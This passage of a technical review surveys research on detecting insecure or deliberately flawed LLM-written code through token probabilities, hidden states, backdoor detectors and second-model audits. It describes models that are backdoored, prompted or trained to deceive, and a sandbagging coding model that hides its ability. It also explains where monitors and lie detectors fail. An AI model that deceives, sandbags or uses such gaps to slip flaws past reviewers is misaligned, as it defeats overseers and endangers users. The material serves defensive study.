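Even if a model writes the same secure program every time, its choice may depend on details of the prompt that should not matter. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) altered the CWEval prompts one token at a time and tested the code from three open models in five programming languages. For each token, they made six versions with one character changed, six with three characters changed and six with the whole token replaced. Prompts of 100 to 146 tokens therefore had roughly 1,800 to 2,600 altered versions each.

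In one task, DeepSeek-Coder-33B had to write a program that unpacks an archive into a folder. With the original prompt, it included a check that every file in the archive would end up inside that folder. When the researchers changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV", the model left out the check, so a malicious archive could write files elsewhere on the computer. The new program still looked careful because it checked that the archive and the folder existed. Prompt changes could also help, as when altering the words "user ID" in another prompt led Qwen3-Coder to add a check it had previously omitted.

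Most changes had no such effect. At most positions, only a few of the 18 variants altered the result. With more than a thousand variants of each prompt, some were bound to alter it. But harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones, especially for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder.

Sternfeld and colleagues generated three programs from each unaltered prompt, and the test results differed in only 2 of 324 cases. This stability doesn't mean the models were confident. The temperature was 0, so each model always took its most probable token, even if the top two candidates had probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. In a near-tie like that, a typo could easily change which token was chosen. A monitor with access to token probabilities would detect the high entropy at that position, but one that compared repeated outputs would miss it.

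Near-ties can't explain all of the changes, though. Sternfeld and colleagues also generated ten programs from each prompt at a temperature of 0.8 and counted a change only if it was statistically significant. A shift in probability from 0.51 to 0.49 would never show up in ten samples, yet significant changes appeared for every model and language, so some alterations to the prompt must shift the probabilities a great deal. A model could then be nearly certain of the secure program with one prompt and nearly certain of the insecure one after a typo.

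Stable confidence therefore shows only that the model would write much the same code again from the same prompt. Sampling from several slightly reworded prompts would better test whether a security check is there by luck. This would take more computation, and someone would still need a way to tell the secure programs from the insecure ones, since both would pass the ordinary tests.

### Signals in hidden states

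Hidden states, which helped Klassert predict failed tests, may also contain information about security. Sternfeld and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a model's program would both work and be secure, using the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before it had written any code. They sorted the weaknesses into two groups of nine.

| Group | Typical secure version | Mean AUROC | Examples |
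|---|---|---|---|
| Input handling | Adds a check or cleans the input | 0.753 | Command injection 0.830, SQL injection 0.780 |
| Secure defaults | Changes one setting or function | 0.674 | Unsafe temporary file 0.690, weak DSA key 0.584 |

Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the model determines early whether a function will include a check, because the check changes the function's structure, but may not determine a key size until it reaches that token. They assigned the weaknesses to the groups by hand and say the pattern needs independent confirmation. The classifiers also predicted whether code was both working and secure, so part of their success may come from recognising prompts that lead to broken programs.

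If the explanation is right, token probabilities should be more useful for detecting insecure settings than missing checks. When a model is uncertain whether to write a 1024-bit or a 2048-bit key, that uncertainty must appear in the probabilities at one position. But a model that almost always writes 1024 would show no such uncertainty, and a model that skips a check may already be so committed to skipping it that the next token is nearly certain.

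*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) compared secure and vulnerable programs that Llama-3.1-8B had written from the same prompt. Simple classifiers on the model's hidden states distinguished the two with 71% to 87% accuracy across five types of weakness, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifiers used hidden states averaged over the whole program, so they may have detected a dangerous call after the model had written it. The labels came from CodeQL, so they favour flaws that leave a visible pattern.

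Yan and Yao also switched off the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, one at a time to measure how much each affected the model's preference for the secure program over the vulnerable one. The heads whose activity best revealed a vulnerability were not the ones that most influenced that preference, and the correlation between the two rankings was close to zero. A model can thus contain information about a flaw in heads that have little effect on its token probabilities.

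Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, describe models as "often aware" of vulnerabilities while writing them. They averaged the difference between a model's hidden states for secure and insecure code to get a direction that represents security. In their example, the hidden states pointed away from that direction as the model processed a password function that used MD5, an outdated hash. The word "aware" suggests more than a geometric relationship of this kind shows.

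Wendlinger and colleagues also added subtle bugs to working programs to find a direction for functional correctness, which they compared with the one for security. The similarity between the two directions, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, was 0.02 for Llama-3.1 and between 0.09 and 0.44 for four other models. If models represent the two properties largely separately, a confidence score could track one fairly well and the other hardly at all.

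## What happens to token probabilities when a model is wrong on purpose?

In the experiments so far, nobody asked the models for flawed code. A deliberate flaw could be more or less probable than an honest mistake, depending on what led the model to write it. In the age check example, if the model has a hidden instruction to turn away 18-year-olds, `>` is the correct way to follow it, and the probability of `>` might rise from 0.50 to nearly 1. If the instruction is to make any subtle mistake, the model could write `>`, change 18 to 21, or put the bug in another function, and each option gets only a share of the probability.

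Most of the evidence comes from outside programming, and the experiments differ in how they get the model to produce bad output. Some researchers train a model to produce one fixed text, some prompt it to deceive, and some train it to give false answers to many different questions. Token probabilities behave differently in each case.

### A memorised output is unusually certain

The strongest signal comes from backdoors that always produce the same text. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on partly poisoned data. Whenever a prompt contained the trigger, such as a nonsense word or the style of Shakespeare, the training answer was the same string. In the main experiment, the string was a one-line command that downloads a program from an attacker's server and runs it.

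Repetition makes a string like this very predictable. If the training set has $|D|$ examples, the attacker has poisoned a share $\lambda$ of them, and training passes over the data $E$ times, the model sees the attacker's string

$$F = |D| \times E \times \lambda$$

times. With 10,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, and three passes, that is 3,000 times, while the model sees each clean answer only three times. Every repetition raises the probability of the same tokens in the same order. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model was already very likely to reproduce a text that appeared 359 times in its training data. Ordinary writing has points where a sentence could continue in several ways, and the top probability drops there. A memorised string has no such points, so the probability stays high from start to finish. They call this "sequence lock".

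The ConfGuard detector counts consecutive tokens for which the model's top candidate has a probability above 0.99. Any lower value resets the count to zero, and a count above 10 stops the model and raises an alarm. Eleven tokens at 0.99 have a joint probability of about 0.90, so the detector flags passages that the model would repeat in about nine out of ten samples or more from the same starting point.

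ConfGuard caught an average of 94.1% to 99.8% of the backdoored answers across five kinds of trigger, depending on the model and the data. Its average false-alarm rates ran from 1.4% to 18.6%, and the rate reached 27.6% for the worst combination of model, data and trigger. The check added 0.02 seconds to a response that took 5.42 seconds. A test based on perplexity under a different model, GPT-2, did much worse, with average false-alarm rates of 15% to 63%.

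With this kind of backdoor, high confidence is the warning sign. The rule probably wouldn't work as well on code. Wang and colleagues tested three target strings on two question-answering collections and one set of chat conversations, none of which involved writing programs. In the question-answering data, clean training answers consisted of "The answer is" and the chosen option. Many such answers have fewer than eleven tokens, which probably keeps false alarms down.

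The chat data are closer to normal use, and average false-alarm rates there were 3.8% to 6.0%. But the researchers cut off every response after 50 tokens, and a program can easily have 1,000. If each stretch of 50 tokens had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of clean programs of that length would trigger at least one. Code may well trigger more false alarms than chat, because import lists, licence notices and standard opening lines are often as predictable as a memorised string.

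The explanation also depends on the text being the same each time. A vulnerability usually has to fit the surrounding program's variable names and structure, so even a model that plants the same weakness everywhere would write it differently in each program. The model would be repeating a habit, such as leaving out a check, which may not produce the same eleven-token sequence every time.

### Instructions to deceive have no consistent effect

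*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had no backdoor but received prompts that asked for falsehoods or pressured them to mislead. It tested Qwen3-32B, GLM-4.7-Flash and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B on 100 ethical dilemmas with two options each, 300 DeceptionBench scenarios with conflicting motives (such as a salesperson writing an advertisement for counterfeit fashion), and 334 MASK items about known facts and disinformation.

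The researchers tested each model under several system prompts. In a neutral prompt they asked for an answer, in another they asked for a correct answer delivered persuasively, and in three others they asked for a factually incorrect answer in different tones. They then compared the mean token probability of the responses to the same question under different prompts.

Asking for a falsehood made gpt-oss-20B's text less predictable. In comparisons under matching settings, its mean token probability fell by 0.03 to 0.07 and its entropy rose by 0.09 to 0.23 nats. On the ethical dilemmas, GLM's text also became less predictable, but by a smaller amount, while Qwen's became more predictable. Qwen's mean probability rose by 0.02 to 0.04 and its entropy fell by 0.06 to 0.14 nats. On the other two collections, the effects on Qwen and GLM were mostly small. Because the direction of the change differed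 between models, it cannot be used on its own to tell whether a model was told to deceive.

These averages cover everything the model wrote, including its reasoning. On the ethical dilemmas, the mean probability of Qwen's final answer tokens, measured separately, fell from 0.97 under the neutral prompt to between 0.77 and 0.85 when the prompt asked for a falsehood, even though the response as a whole became slightly more predictable. The other two models' answer token probabilities hardly changed. The comparison leaves out responses where the researchers could not locate the answer, but it suggests that an average over a long output can hide a change in the few tokens that matter, as it can with ordinary bugs.

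The models also gave deceptive answers when the prompt didn't ask for a falsehood. Under the neutral prompt, a judge model flagged 47% of Qwen's answers on DeceptionBench as deceptive, 57% of GLM's and 11% of gpt-oss-20B's. The judge's input was the question, the tested model's reasoning and the expected answer, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators (an F1 score of 0.92 out of 1 on deceptive answers).

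Asad and colleagues had the model rate, alongside each answer, how likely the answer was to be factually correct ("belief") and how firmly it could defend the answer ("commitment"). They then tested how well various scores ranked deceptive answers above honest ones when no prompt had asked for a falsehood. The table shows the AUROCs, with low confidence treated as a sign of deception.

| Model and questions | Self-rated belief | P(True) | Mean token probability |
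|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20B, DeceptionBench | 0.60 | not available | 0.75 |

Deceptive answers tended to have lower token probabilities, but for Qwen and GLM the self-rating was always a better indicator of deception. Token probability was the better indicator for gpt-oss-20B, though that result is based on only about 30 deceptive answers.

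On the ethical dilemmas, Qwen's self-rated belief in its deceptive answers stayed close to zero even when it was told to project certainty. One prompt asked only for an honest-sounding falsehood, and another asked for a falsehood and told the model to project as much certainty as it could justify. Average commitment to the deceptive answers was 0.44 with the first prompt and 0.85 with the second, while average belief was 0.07 and 0.05.

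It is less clear what the rating measures. In the counterfeit example, Qwen suggested describing the goods in ways that resembled luxury brands without naming any, and rated this answer "almost certainly incorrect". The scenario described the goods as fake, so the model needed no hidden knowledge to rate the answer low. When Asad and colleagues showed Qwen and GLM their own answers in a fresh conversation, without the original instructions, the average belief was 0.16 to 0.56 for deceptive answers and 0.77 to 0.81 for honest ones. The rating therefore comes at least partly from rereading the answer. For code, it would help only if the model could recognise the flaw on reading it. The models also weren't told to hide their doubts about whether an answer was true, whereas a coding agent trying to get a flaw past a reviewer would have a reason to hide them.

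### Training can make false answers look believed

Asad and colleagues also tested backdoored models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely when the user's message contained a female name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp. Six of the twelve combinations of model and trigger worked reliably enough to analyse, and together they produced 877 false answers.

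| Model and trigger | Mean token probability, correct answers without the trigger | Mean token probability, false answers with it | Self-rated belief in false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, female name | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-3-27B, morning time | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, greeting | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, morning time | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, female name | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
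| Qwen2.5-72B, greeting | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Models prompted to give false answers had an average belief in those answers of between 0.05 and 0.12. The backdoored models' average belief in their false answers was much higher, reaching 0.84 and 0.87 for two of them. Their written reasoning usually treated the false answer as correct. The judge model flagged only 11% to 25% of these answers as deceptive because it found no attempt to mislead.

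Token probabilities still separated false answers from correct ones in five of the six cases, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.98. The highest value came from Gemma with the morning timestamp, where belief had an AUROC of only 0.81. In the sixth case, Qwen2.5-72B with a female name, belief, commitment and token probability all failed to separate the answers, with AUROCs of 0.53, 0.50 and 0.45 respectively.

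In most of these models, the planted output was less probable than normal output, whereas ConfGuard relies on it being more probable. This is probably because the models had to write more than they were trained to. They were trained to answer with a single word, "True" or "False", but the experiment asked for an explanation, an answer and two ratings. Even if the word "False" had become automatic, the model still had to write a justification for it, and many different justifications were possible.

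The comparison is also confounded, because the false answers all came from prompts with a trigger and the correct ones from prompts without it. If the trigger changes the model's writing in other ways, such as by making its explanations less predictable, the token probabilities may reflect the trigger rather than the falsehood. Comparing false and correct answers from triggered prompts alone would settle this, though some of the models gave very few correct answers once triggered.

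What a model learns in training seems to matter more than whether it was trained. In another experiment, Asad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on nearly 22,000 ethical scenarios, always with the unethical option as the target. Under the neutral prompt, the model's commitment to its answers on the two other collections rose by about 0.10, and its average belief hardly changed. This training taught the model which option to choose, while the backdoors had taught it that particular statements were true or false.

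The same fine-tuning lowered entropy in every matched comparison and raised mean token probability in 10 of 13, measured over honest and deceptive answers together. Fine-tuning can therefore shift a model's overall confidence, so a threshold chosen beforehand may be wrong afterwards even if the training had nothing to do with deception.

### A lie detector that stopped working

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared models prompted to lie with models trained to lie. In the prompted case, system prompts led models to give false answers to trivia questions that they could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. To train models to lie, the researchers fine-tuned 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One type treated the user as female but denied knowing the user's gender, another deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English, and a third invented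 academic citations.

One of their four detectors uses log-probabilities, though not those of the lie itself. After the suspect answer, the model gets 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and the detector records the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each. A simple classifier, trained on honest and lying conversations, then uses the 50 differences to predict whether the suspect answer was a lie. The idea is that a model will answer other questions slightly differently just after lying.

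This detector's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.50 on the trained models. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.) The AUROC fell less, from 0.93 to 0.62, so the scores still contained a little information but the threshold no longer fitted. Two detectors based on the models' hidden states also dropped, one from 0.85 to 0.52 and the other from 0.81 to 0.65.

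The log-probability detector's failure on the gender behaviour may have more to do with the kind of lie than with training the model to lie. When Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to produce the same behaviour in a model without that training, the detector was still close to chance. The evidence that training hides the lie is stronger for one of the hidden-state detectors, because it scored 0.85 on the prompted version.

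The only detector that did well on trained models was another language model, which read the suspect model's written reasoning and scored 0.82. That score overstates how well the detector works, because the researchers kept only conversations in which the reasoning showed that the model knew the truth. They needed that reasoning as proof that the model was lying.

That need for proof is a problem for the whole field. A model trained to say something false may have learned it as an automatic response, or may treat it as true in everything else it writes. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing models built for this kind of research and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The backdoored models that rated their false answers at 0.84 and 0.87 may be examples, in which case a detector had no lie to find. A coding model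 could also learn to write unsalted password functions without representing them as flawed anywhere.

### Planted flaws in code

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, describes a model trained to make plausible coding mistakes. The study was about sandbagging, where a model conceals what it can do by performing badly. The researchers prompted a model to write code with subtle errors that a beginner might make, removed the prompts, and fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on the results along with other data. The fine-tuned model, Tarun, solved 41% of the problems in BigCodeBench, but 54% when the input contained a particular password, so it had kept the ability to do better.

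Some of Tarun's errors looked deliberate. An automated review of its output found cases where it subtracted 1 from a variable for no apparent reason or multiplied a value by 10 unnecessarily. A reader of the code could notice these mistakes, whatever probability the model gave them. Taylor and colleagues did not investigate methods based on uncertainty or calibration, so their results don't show whether these mistakes had low token probabilities.

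Other work uses perplexity to clean data before a model trains on it. In *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity*, Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for dead code, lines that have no effect when the program runs. Attackers insert such lines into training examples as triggers, for example a loop that runs only while a random number between 0 and 1 is greater than 68.

The filter DEPA makes versions of a program that are each missing one line, then uses the open model CodeLlama to compute the perplexity of each version together with the program's description. Line $i$'s score is the average perplexity of all the versions missing some other line, so it is high when deleting line $i$ makes the program more predictable. DEPA flags lines that score more than 1.5 standard deviations above the program's average.

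With 5% of the programs poisoned, DEPA had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.50 to 0.61 for methods that look at single tokens. It also located the inserted code with a precision of 0.85, compared with 0.20 to 0.41. But its average F1 score for telling poisoned programs from clean ones was only 0.28. The token-based methods scored 0.09 to 0.14, and flagging every program would score about 0.095. Even if DEPA caught every poisoned program, an F1 of 0.28 would mean about five out of six flagged programs were clean.

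Dead code is relatively easy for a perplexity filter to catch, because it is unrelated to the program's task and looks out of place. An unsalted hash in a password function does part of the job and is common enough that an outside model may assign it low perplexity.

DEPA and ConfGuard also look for opposite signs of the same kind of attack. A fixed snippet of inserted code is surprising to a model that has never seen it, while a model trained on thousands of copies would write it with near certainty. CleanGen, an earlier defence that Wang and colleagues tested for comparison, uses this difference by comparing the suspect model's token probabilities with those of a clean reference model and replacing tokens where the two differ widely. On Llama, it caught an average of 71% to 94% of backdoored answers, with false alarms on 2% to 54% of clean ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the many false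 alarms on one dataset to ordinary differences between the two models, such as size and training.

Research on backdoors in code completion has mostly relied on evidence other than token probabilities. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) try to find the training files responsible for a malicious completion that a user has reported. A language model writes a structured description of the unsafe behaviour, a search retrieves training files with similar code, and the language model decides which of them contain the same behaviour. The researchers report high accuracy across ten types of attack. The method doesn't use token probabilities, and it only works after somebody has noticed the bad completion.

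Their experiments do show that a code backdoor may involve little repetition. Most of the attacks used 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean files. With three passes over the data, a model would see the planted pattern 60 times, compared with 3,000 in the calculation behind ConfGuard. Nobody has shown that sequence lock still appears with so few repetitions.

### How far these results apply to varied code flaws

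None of these studies measured the token probabilities of varied flaws that a model had deliberately written into code. The closest results come from trivia, chat and ethical dilemmas, and they may not apply to code. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews a backdoor research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It reports that detection techniques that work in one domain, such as image recognition, often fail in another, such as language.

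A simple calculation gives some idea of what to expect from a model like Tarun. Suppose every training program contains exactly one mistake, equally likely to be at any of five places, and only one mistake is possible at each place. A model that has learned this pattern perfectly gives the mistake a probability of 20% at the first place. If it writes the correct code there, the probability rises to 25% at the second place, and then to 33%, 50% and 100% if it keeps writing correct code. Averaged over many programs, the mistakes it writes would have a probability of 46%, and the correct choices at the same five places 86%.

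In that case, planted flaws would on average be less probable than sound code, and a reviewer who started with the least probable tokens would find many of them early. But the calculation applies only if the model makes its choices as it writes the code. If it first reasons about the task and settles on using `>` in place of `>=`, the uncertainty is in the reasoning, where several plans were possible. By the time it writes the line, `>` is almost certain. The flawed code would then have high token probabilities, although anyone who could read the reasoning would see the plan.

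A planted mistake with a probability of 46% is more probable than many harmless variable names, so it would stand out only when compared with similar decisions elsewhere in the program.

The results from outside programming probably apply best to code where the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject. For example, a model that has seen one exact snippet thousands of times should write it with high confidence whether it is a sentence or a line of code. The results on self-rated belief are a weaker guide, since a false statement about birds or handbags is easier to recognise than a missing bounds check. The backdoored version of Qwen2.5-72B shows that a falsehood trained into a model can be undetectable from any of the confidence scores, at least for yes-or-no questions.

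The missing measurement would not be hard to make. Taylor and colleagues have released Tarun, and its password provides a natural control because the model can attempt the same problem with and without it. A researcher could mark the lines that caused each failure and compare the probabilities the model gave them with those it gave its other lines. The researcher would also need to make this comparison for the bugs Tarun writes with the password, since it still fails 46% of the problems then, and those failures are presumably unintentional.

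## Does a second reading of the finished code find what the writer's confidence misses?

An auditor reads a program after the generator has finished it, so it can detect a flaw that the generator repeats in every sample. But if the auditor only scores each token by its probability, unusual variable names will still score worse than common mistakes. Several methods try to avoid this by comparing two probabilities for the same text.

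### Rare is not the same as suspicious

Suppose a text came from one of two sources, and a reviewer knows how probable it is under each. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem in statistics from 1933, gives the best way to tell the sources apart. The reviewer divides the two probabilities and raises an alarm when the ratio passes a threshold:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(x)}{p_{\text{trusted}}(x)}$$

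No other test with the same false alarm rate catches more of the suspect source's texts. Here are three choices in a program, with invented probabilities under a model that may have a backdoor and under a trusted one.

| Choice in the code | Suspect model | Trusted model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of twenty equally good variable names | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Call to an attacker's server | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 |
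| Password hash without a salt | 0.98 | 0.70 | 1.4 |

The variable name looks 14 times as suspicious as the unsalted hash when judged only by the trusted model's probability. The ratio of the two models' probabilities doesn't flag the name, which is equally rare under both, but it does flag the call to the server. The unsalted hash barely affects the ratio, because the trusted model would probably have written that too.

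The lemma assumes exact probabilities for both sources. Nobody has those for a saboteur, so practical methods use whatever models are available, and the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

*CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defends against backdoors by comparing the probabilities that a suspect model and a reference model give each token. When the suspect model's probability is at least 20 times the reference model's, CleanGen substitutes the reference model's choice. The researchers tested this on five backdoors in models with 7 billion parameters. Without the defence, the attacker got the desired output on 20% to 77% of triggered prompts, and with it on 0% to 3%. One of the backdoors inserted the line `print("pwned!")` into generated code, and its success rate fell from 45% to zero.

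The defence replaces a token only when the suspect model's probability for it is at least 20 times the reference model's. Because no probability exceeds 1, it can only replace tokens to which the reference model gives 5% or less. A stray `print("pwned!")` easily qualifies. The defence would miss an unsalted hash to which the reference model gives 70%, because the ratio of the two probabilities can't exceed 1.43, however certain the suspect model is.

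Detecting the code attack required looking at single tokens. The software replaced a smaller share of tokens in triggered programs than in ordinary ones, because the planted line was a small part of the output. An alarm based on that share would have missed the attack.

Li and colleagues also tested a reference model that had a backdoor from a different attacker, and the attacks still succeeded at most 5% of the time. If the same attacker has compromised both models, the two probabilities can rise together, and then their ratio doesn't reveal the attack.

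### Scoring by independently trained models

McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, proposes having more than two models each write a solution to a request and score the others' solutions by average log-probability per token. The user keeps the solution with the highest average score from the other models. If one model has a backdoor, the others should give its malicious code a low score.

McDanel proposes this method without experiments, and states that it assumes the models have different origins and the malicious part is large relative to the program. Size matters because the score averages over every token. Suppose a flaw takes up 10 tokens of a 500-token program, and the other models give each of those tokens a log-probability 3 nats lower than that of the expected token. The average falls by 30/500, or 0.06 nats. Ten variable names, each picked from twenty equally good ones, would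 lower it by the same amount.

The score also isn't divided by a second probability, so it favours whatever is common. If most of the models would leave out the salt, the one program that includes it may well rank last.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tests a similar score outside programming. One model answers a question, and a second model computes the perplexity of that answer without generating any text. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, the second model's perplexity detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's entropy. The advantage was smaller on school mathematics (0.62 against 0.58), and on trivia without a supporting text, the first model's entropy did slightly better.

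The score depends on the second model not sharing the first model's error. When Qwen-7B scored trivia answers from Mistral-7B, which was about equally accurate, the AUROC dropped to 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. Gorbett and Jana also warn that the second model may penalise a correct answer for being worded differently from its own. They leave code to future work, and this could be a serious problem there.

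On the mathematics problems, having the second model work out its own answer and checking whether the two answers matched was far more effective, with an AUROC of 0.90. The equivalent for code would be to have a second model write the same program and compare what the two programs do. This takes more computation and, like any comparison of behaviour, can miss a vulnerability unless one of the test inputs is an attack.

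### How independent are the models?

Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 contest problems in five programming languages. They simulated majority voting, in which a test counts as passed if most of the programs in a group pass it. With groups of five, the share of problems solved rose from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all the programs in a group came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain.

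In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-launch decision program. They had coding agents write it instead, using 23 models and three programming languages. They then ran the 48 programs that passed an initial screening on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and list shared training data as another possible cause.

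Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. A second model can therefore be a useful check even though its mistakes overlap with the first one's.

The overlap between models' mistakes may be growing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the agreement expected from their accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar errors among accurate models, and among those with the same developer or base architecture. Choosing an auditor from another company should help, but choosing a more capable one won't necessarily make its mistakes more independent of the writer's.

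None of these four studies measured vulnerabilities. The overlap could be larger for security flaws, since ordinary tests during training penalise functional bugs but not flaws such as unsalted hashes.

### Audit pressure, step by step

Rahman and colleagues give one model two different instructions, rather than looking for a second model that behaves differently. They call the resulting score audit pressure.

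The researchers first delete the program's comments, so that a note such as "prevent path traversal" can't make the auditor more likely to judge the code safe. They then give the auditor the original task, the program and a request to review the code either for security vulnerabilities, as an attacker would, or for readability and style. Both requests include an instruction to output the code unchanged if nothing needs fixing. The researchers record the auditor's probability of copying each token $c_t$ unchanged, rather than having it write a review.

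Subtracting the two log-probabilities gives the token's audit pressure:

$$d_t = \ln p_{\text{style}}(c_t) - \ln p_{\text{security}}(c_t)$$

The score is positive when the auditor is less likely to copy the token in the security review than in the style review. If it would rename a variable in both reviews, the two effects cancel. The scores for a whole program add up to the logarithm of a likelihood ratio that compares the two instructions instead of two sources.

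Rahman and colleagues then replace negative values with zero and add up the token values in each statement to get its score. The highest-scoring statement is the most likely place for a flaw, and its score is also the program's score. A user with several candidate programs keeps the one with the lowest score.

In their example, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B had to write a function that evaluates a mathematical expression typed by a user. It blocked some inputs and then passed the text to `eval`, which runs any Python code it receives. The program passed its unit tests and failed its security test. DeepSeek's own uncertainty was highest at the list of blocked inputs, while audit pressure was highest at the line with `eval`:

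| Position on the `eval` line | Style review | Security review | Audit pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return`, at the start | 2% | under 1% | at least 0.7 nats |
| Token after `eval` | 51% | under 1% | at least 3.9 nats |

After `eval`, the security review gave a 74% probability to text that would parse the input safely and less than 1% to the program's own token, so that token's score is at least $\ln(0.51/0.01)$, or 3.9 nats. In the first row, the security review alone would have made `return` look very suspicious, because it gave a 91% probability to a comment there instead. But the style review also gave `return` only 2%, so the subtraction removes much of the surprise.

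### How a missing check gets a score

A missing check has no tokens, so its audit pressure is assigned to the token that comes next. For example, a file server might join two paths and then open the file without a check in between. After the join, the security review might give probability 0.8 to starting a check and 0.2 to opening the file, while the style review gives 0.9 to opening it. The token that opens the file then scores $\ln(0.9/0.2)$, or 1.5 nats, even though nothing is wrong with that token. When the method highlights a line, the reviewer should therefore also look for something missing just before it.

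As with the writer's own probabilities, the signal may be weaker if the check could go in several places.

The scores also have an interpretation as probabilities, but it depends on an assumption about how the auditor edits. Rahman and colleagues assume that in a security review the auditor makes every edit it would make in a style review, and independently adds edits for security. If $\lambda_t$ is the chance that a security edit begins at token $t$, then

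$$p_{\text{security}}(c_t) = p_{\text{style}}(c_t)\,(1-\lambda_t)$$

so $d_t = -\ln(1-\lambda_t)$. For the token after `eval`, the chance of a security edit is at least $1 - 0.01/0.51$, or 98%.

The assumption can't be exactly right. An auditor looking for security holes may keep an ugly variable name that it would change in a style review. The security probability is then higher than the style probability, and $\lambda_t$ would have to be negative. Replacing negative scores with zero hides such cases but doesn't explain them, so the 98% is better read as a score than as a literal probability. The method's test results don't depend on the assumption, because they use only the order of the scores.

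Setting negative values to zero is also why the method uses the highest-scoring statement instead of the program's total. Random noise no longer cancels out, so the total grows with the program's length. If each token's score has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, a flawless program of 500 tokens totals about 20 nats, and one of 300 tokens about 12. That gap of 8 nats is twice the minimum score of the token after `eval`. Secure programs are often longer because they include more checks, so using the total would penalize them.

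### Choosing a program and locating the flaw

Rahman and colleagues tested the method on the same programs on which the writer's confidence had worked poorly. Their main auditor was Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They also had each open model audit its own code. The first column of results again covers only sets of six samples that mix secure and insecure working programs.

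| Method | Secure program chosen | Vulnerable statement ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.0% | 9% |
| Static analysers | 55.7% | not tested |
| Writer's confidence | 64.7% | 5% |
| Audit pressure, model audits itself | 67.5% | 51% |
| Yes-or-no question to the 32B auditor | 74.2% | not possible |
| Audit pressure, 32B auditor | 74.3% | 58% |

Asking a yes-or-no question about vulnerabilities, a version of P(True), is as good as audit pressure at choosing secure programs and needs one pass over the code instead of two. Audit pressure is worth using only if the reviewer also wants to know where in the code to look.

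Gorbett and Jana had less success when they asked models a similar question, which gave an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.60. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters and judged answers to trivia and mathematics questions, so the size of the auditor or the type of task could explain the difference.

Audit pressure ranked the vulnerable statement in the top three in 85% of programs. It ranked that statement first in 98% of programs with three to six statements but in 29% of those with more than 35, where a random guess would be right 3% of the time. In the insecure programs written by GPT-4.1-mini, it ranked the vulnerable statement first only 24% of the time. Those programs were apparently longer, since random guessing also did worse on them, at 5%.

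The statement labels favour visible flaws, which biases these figures too. A second test avoids this bias by using 808 pairs of secure and insecure reference solutions and treating the lines that differ within each pair as the flaw. Audit pressure ranked one of those lines first in 77% of pairs, compared with 27% for a random order.

### Flagging single programs is harder

Choosing among six attempts at one task is easier than deciding whether a single program is safe. For single programs, Rahman and colleagues set each method to flag 12% of the secure ones, matching the false-alarm rate of static analysers.

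| Method | Insecure programs flagged |
|---|---|
| Static analysers | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge | 21% |
| Yes-or-no question | 27% |
| Audit pressure | 32% |
| Audit pressure and static analysers together | 37% |

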